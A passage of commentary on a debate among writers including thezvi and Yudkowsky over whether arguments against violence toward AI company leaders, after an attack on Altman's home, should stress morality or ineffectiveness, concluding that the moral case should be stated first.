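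thezvi considers this perhaps the worst argument of all. He had written that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective", and he compares the critics to someone who asks a partner "would you still love me if I was a worm?" and then gets angry at having had to ask. Writers stress that violence fails, in his view, because nearly everyone already agrees that it is immoral.

That agreement may be less complete than he suggests. In the same post, he says polls show that large parts of the public no longer firmly oppose political violence, and he describes Instagram users cheering the attack on Altman's home. If he is right about the polls, a writer addressing the general public can't safely leave out the moral point.

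Yudkowsky's essay relied heavily on the practical case against terrorism. He asked how sure you would have to be that your child had terminal cancer before you started killing puppies, and answered that certainty makes no difference because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. Several commenters were uneasy, including one who felt "a bit confused and dissatisfied" with the whole discussion and understood why long explanations that terrorism wouldn't work disturb readers who expect a loud statement that it is wrong. Yudkowsky had, however, denied on social media that he would approve of terrorism if it were practical.

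Others thought the practical case was overstated. One pointed out that puppies have nothing to do with cancer, whereas Altman has some influence on AI, so the comparison wouldn't persuade someone who believed that removing him would gain time. Another wanted Yudkowsky to distinguish violence that achieves nothing from violence that achieves less than peaceful action. A third asked what should happen if the law refuses to act, and whether any moral principle makes violence by private individuals always wrong. A purely practical argument can't answer the second question.

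The argument from differential harm is especially open to this complaint. The redundancy argument applies to every company, while differential harm depends on which company the attacker would target and how it compares with its rivals at the time. A reader could take "don't attack the careful ones" as permission to attack the others. The differential harm argument alone would be a bad answer to someone seriously considering violence.

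Still, giving a practical reason doesn't withdraw the moral one. A parent who tells a teenager that drunk driving is wrong and that the police will probably catch him isn't giving him permission to drive drunk where there are no police. Someone who has decided that the threat of extinction overrides ordinary morality might ignore the moral reason but listen to the practical one. Writers can prevent most of the misunderstanding by saying that an attack would be wrong whoever the victim was before they explain who would gain from it.
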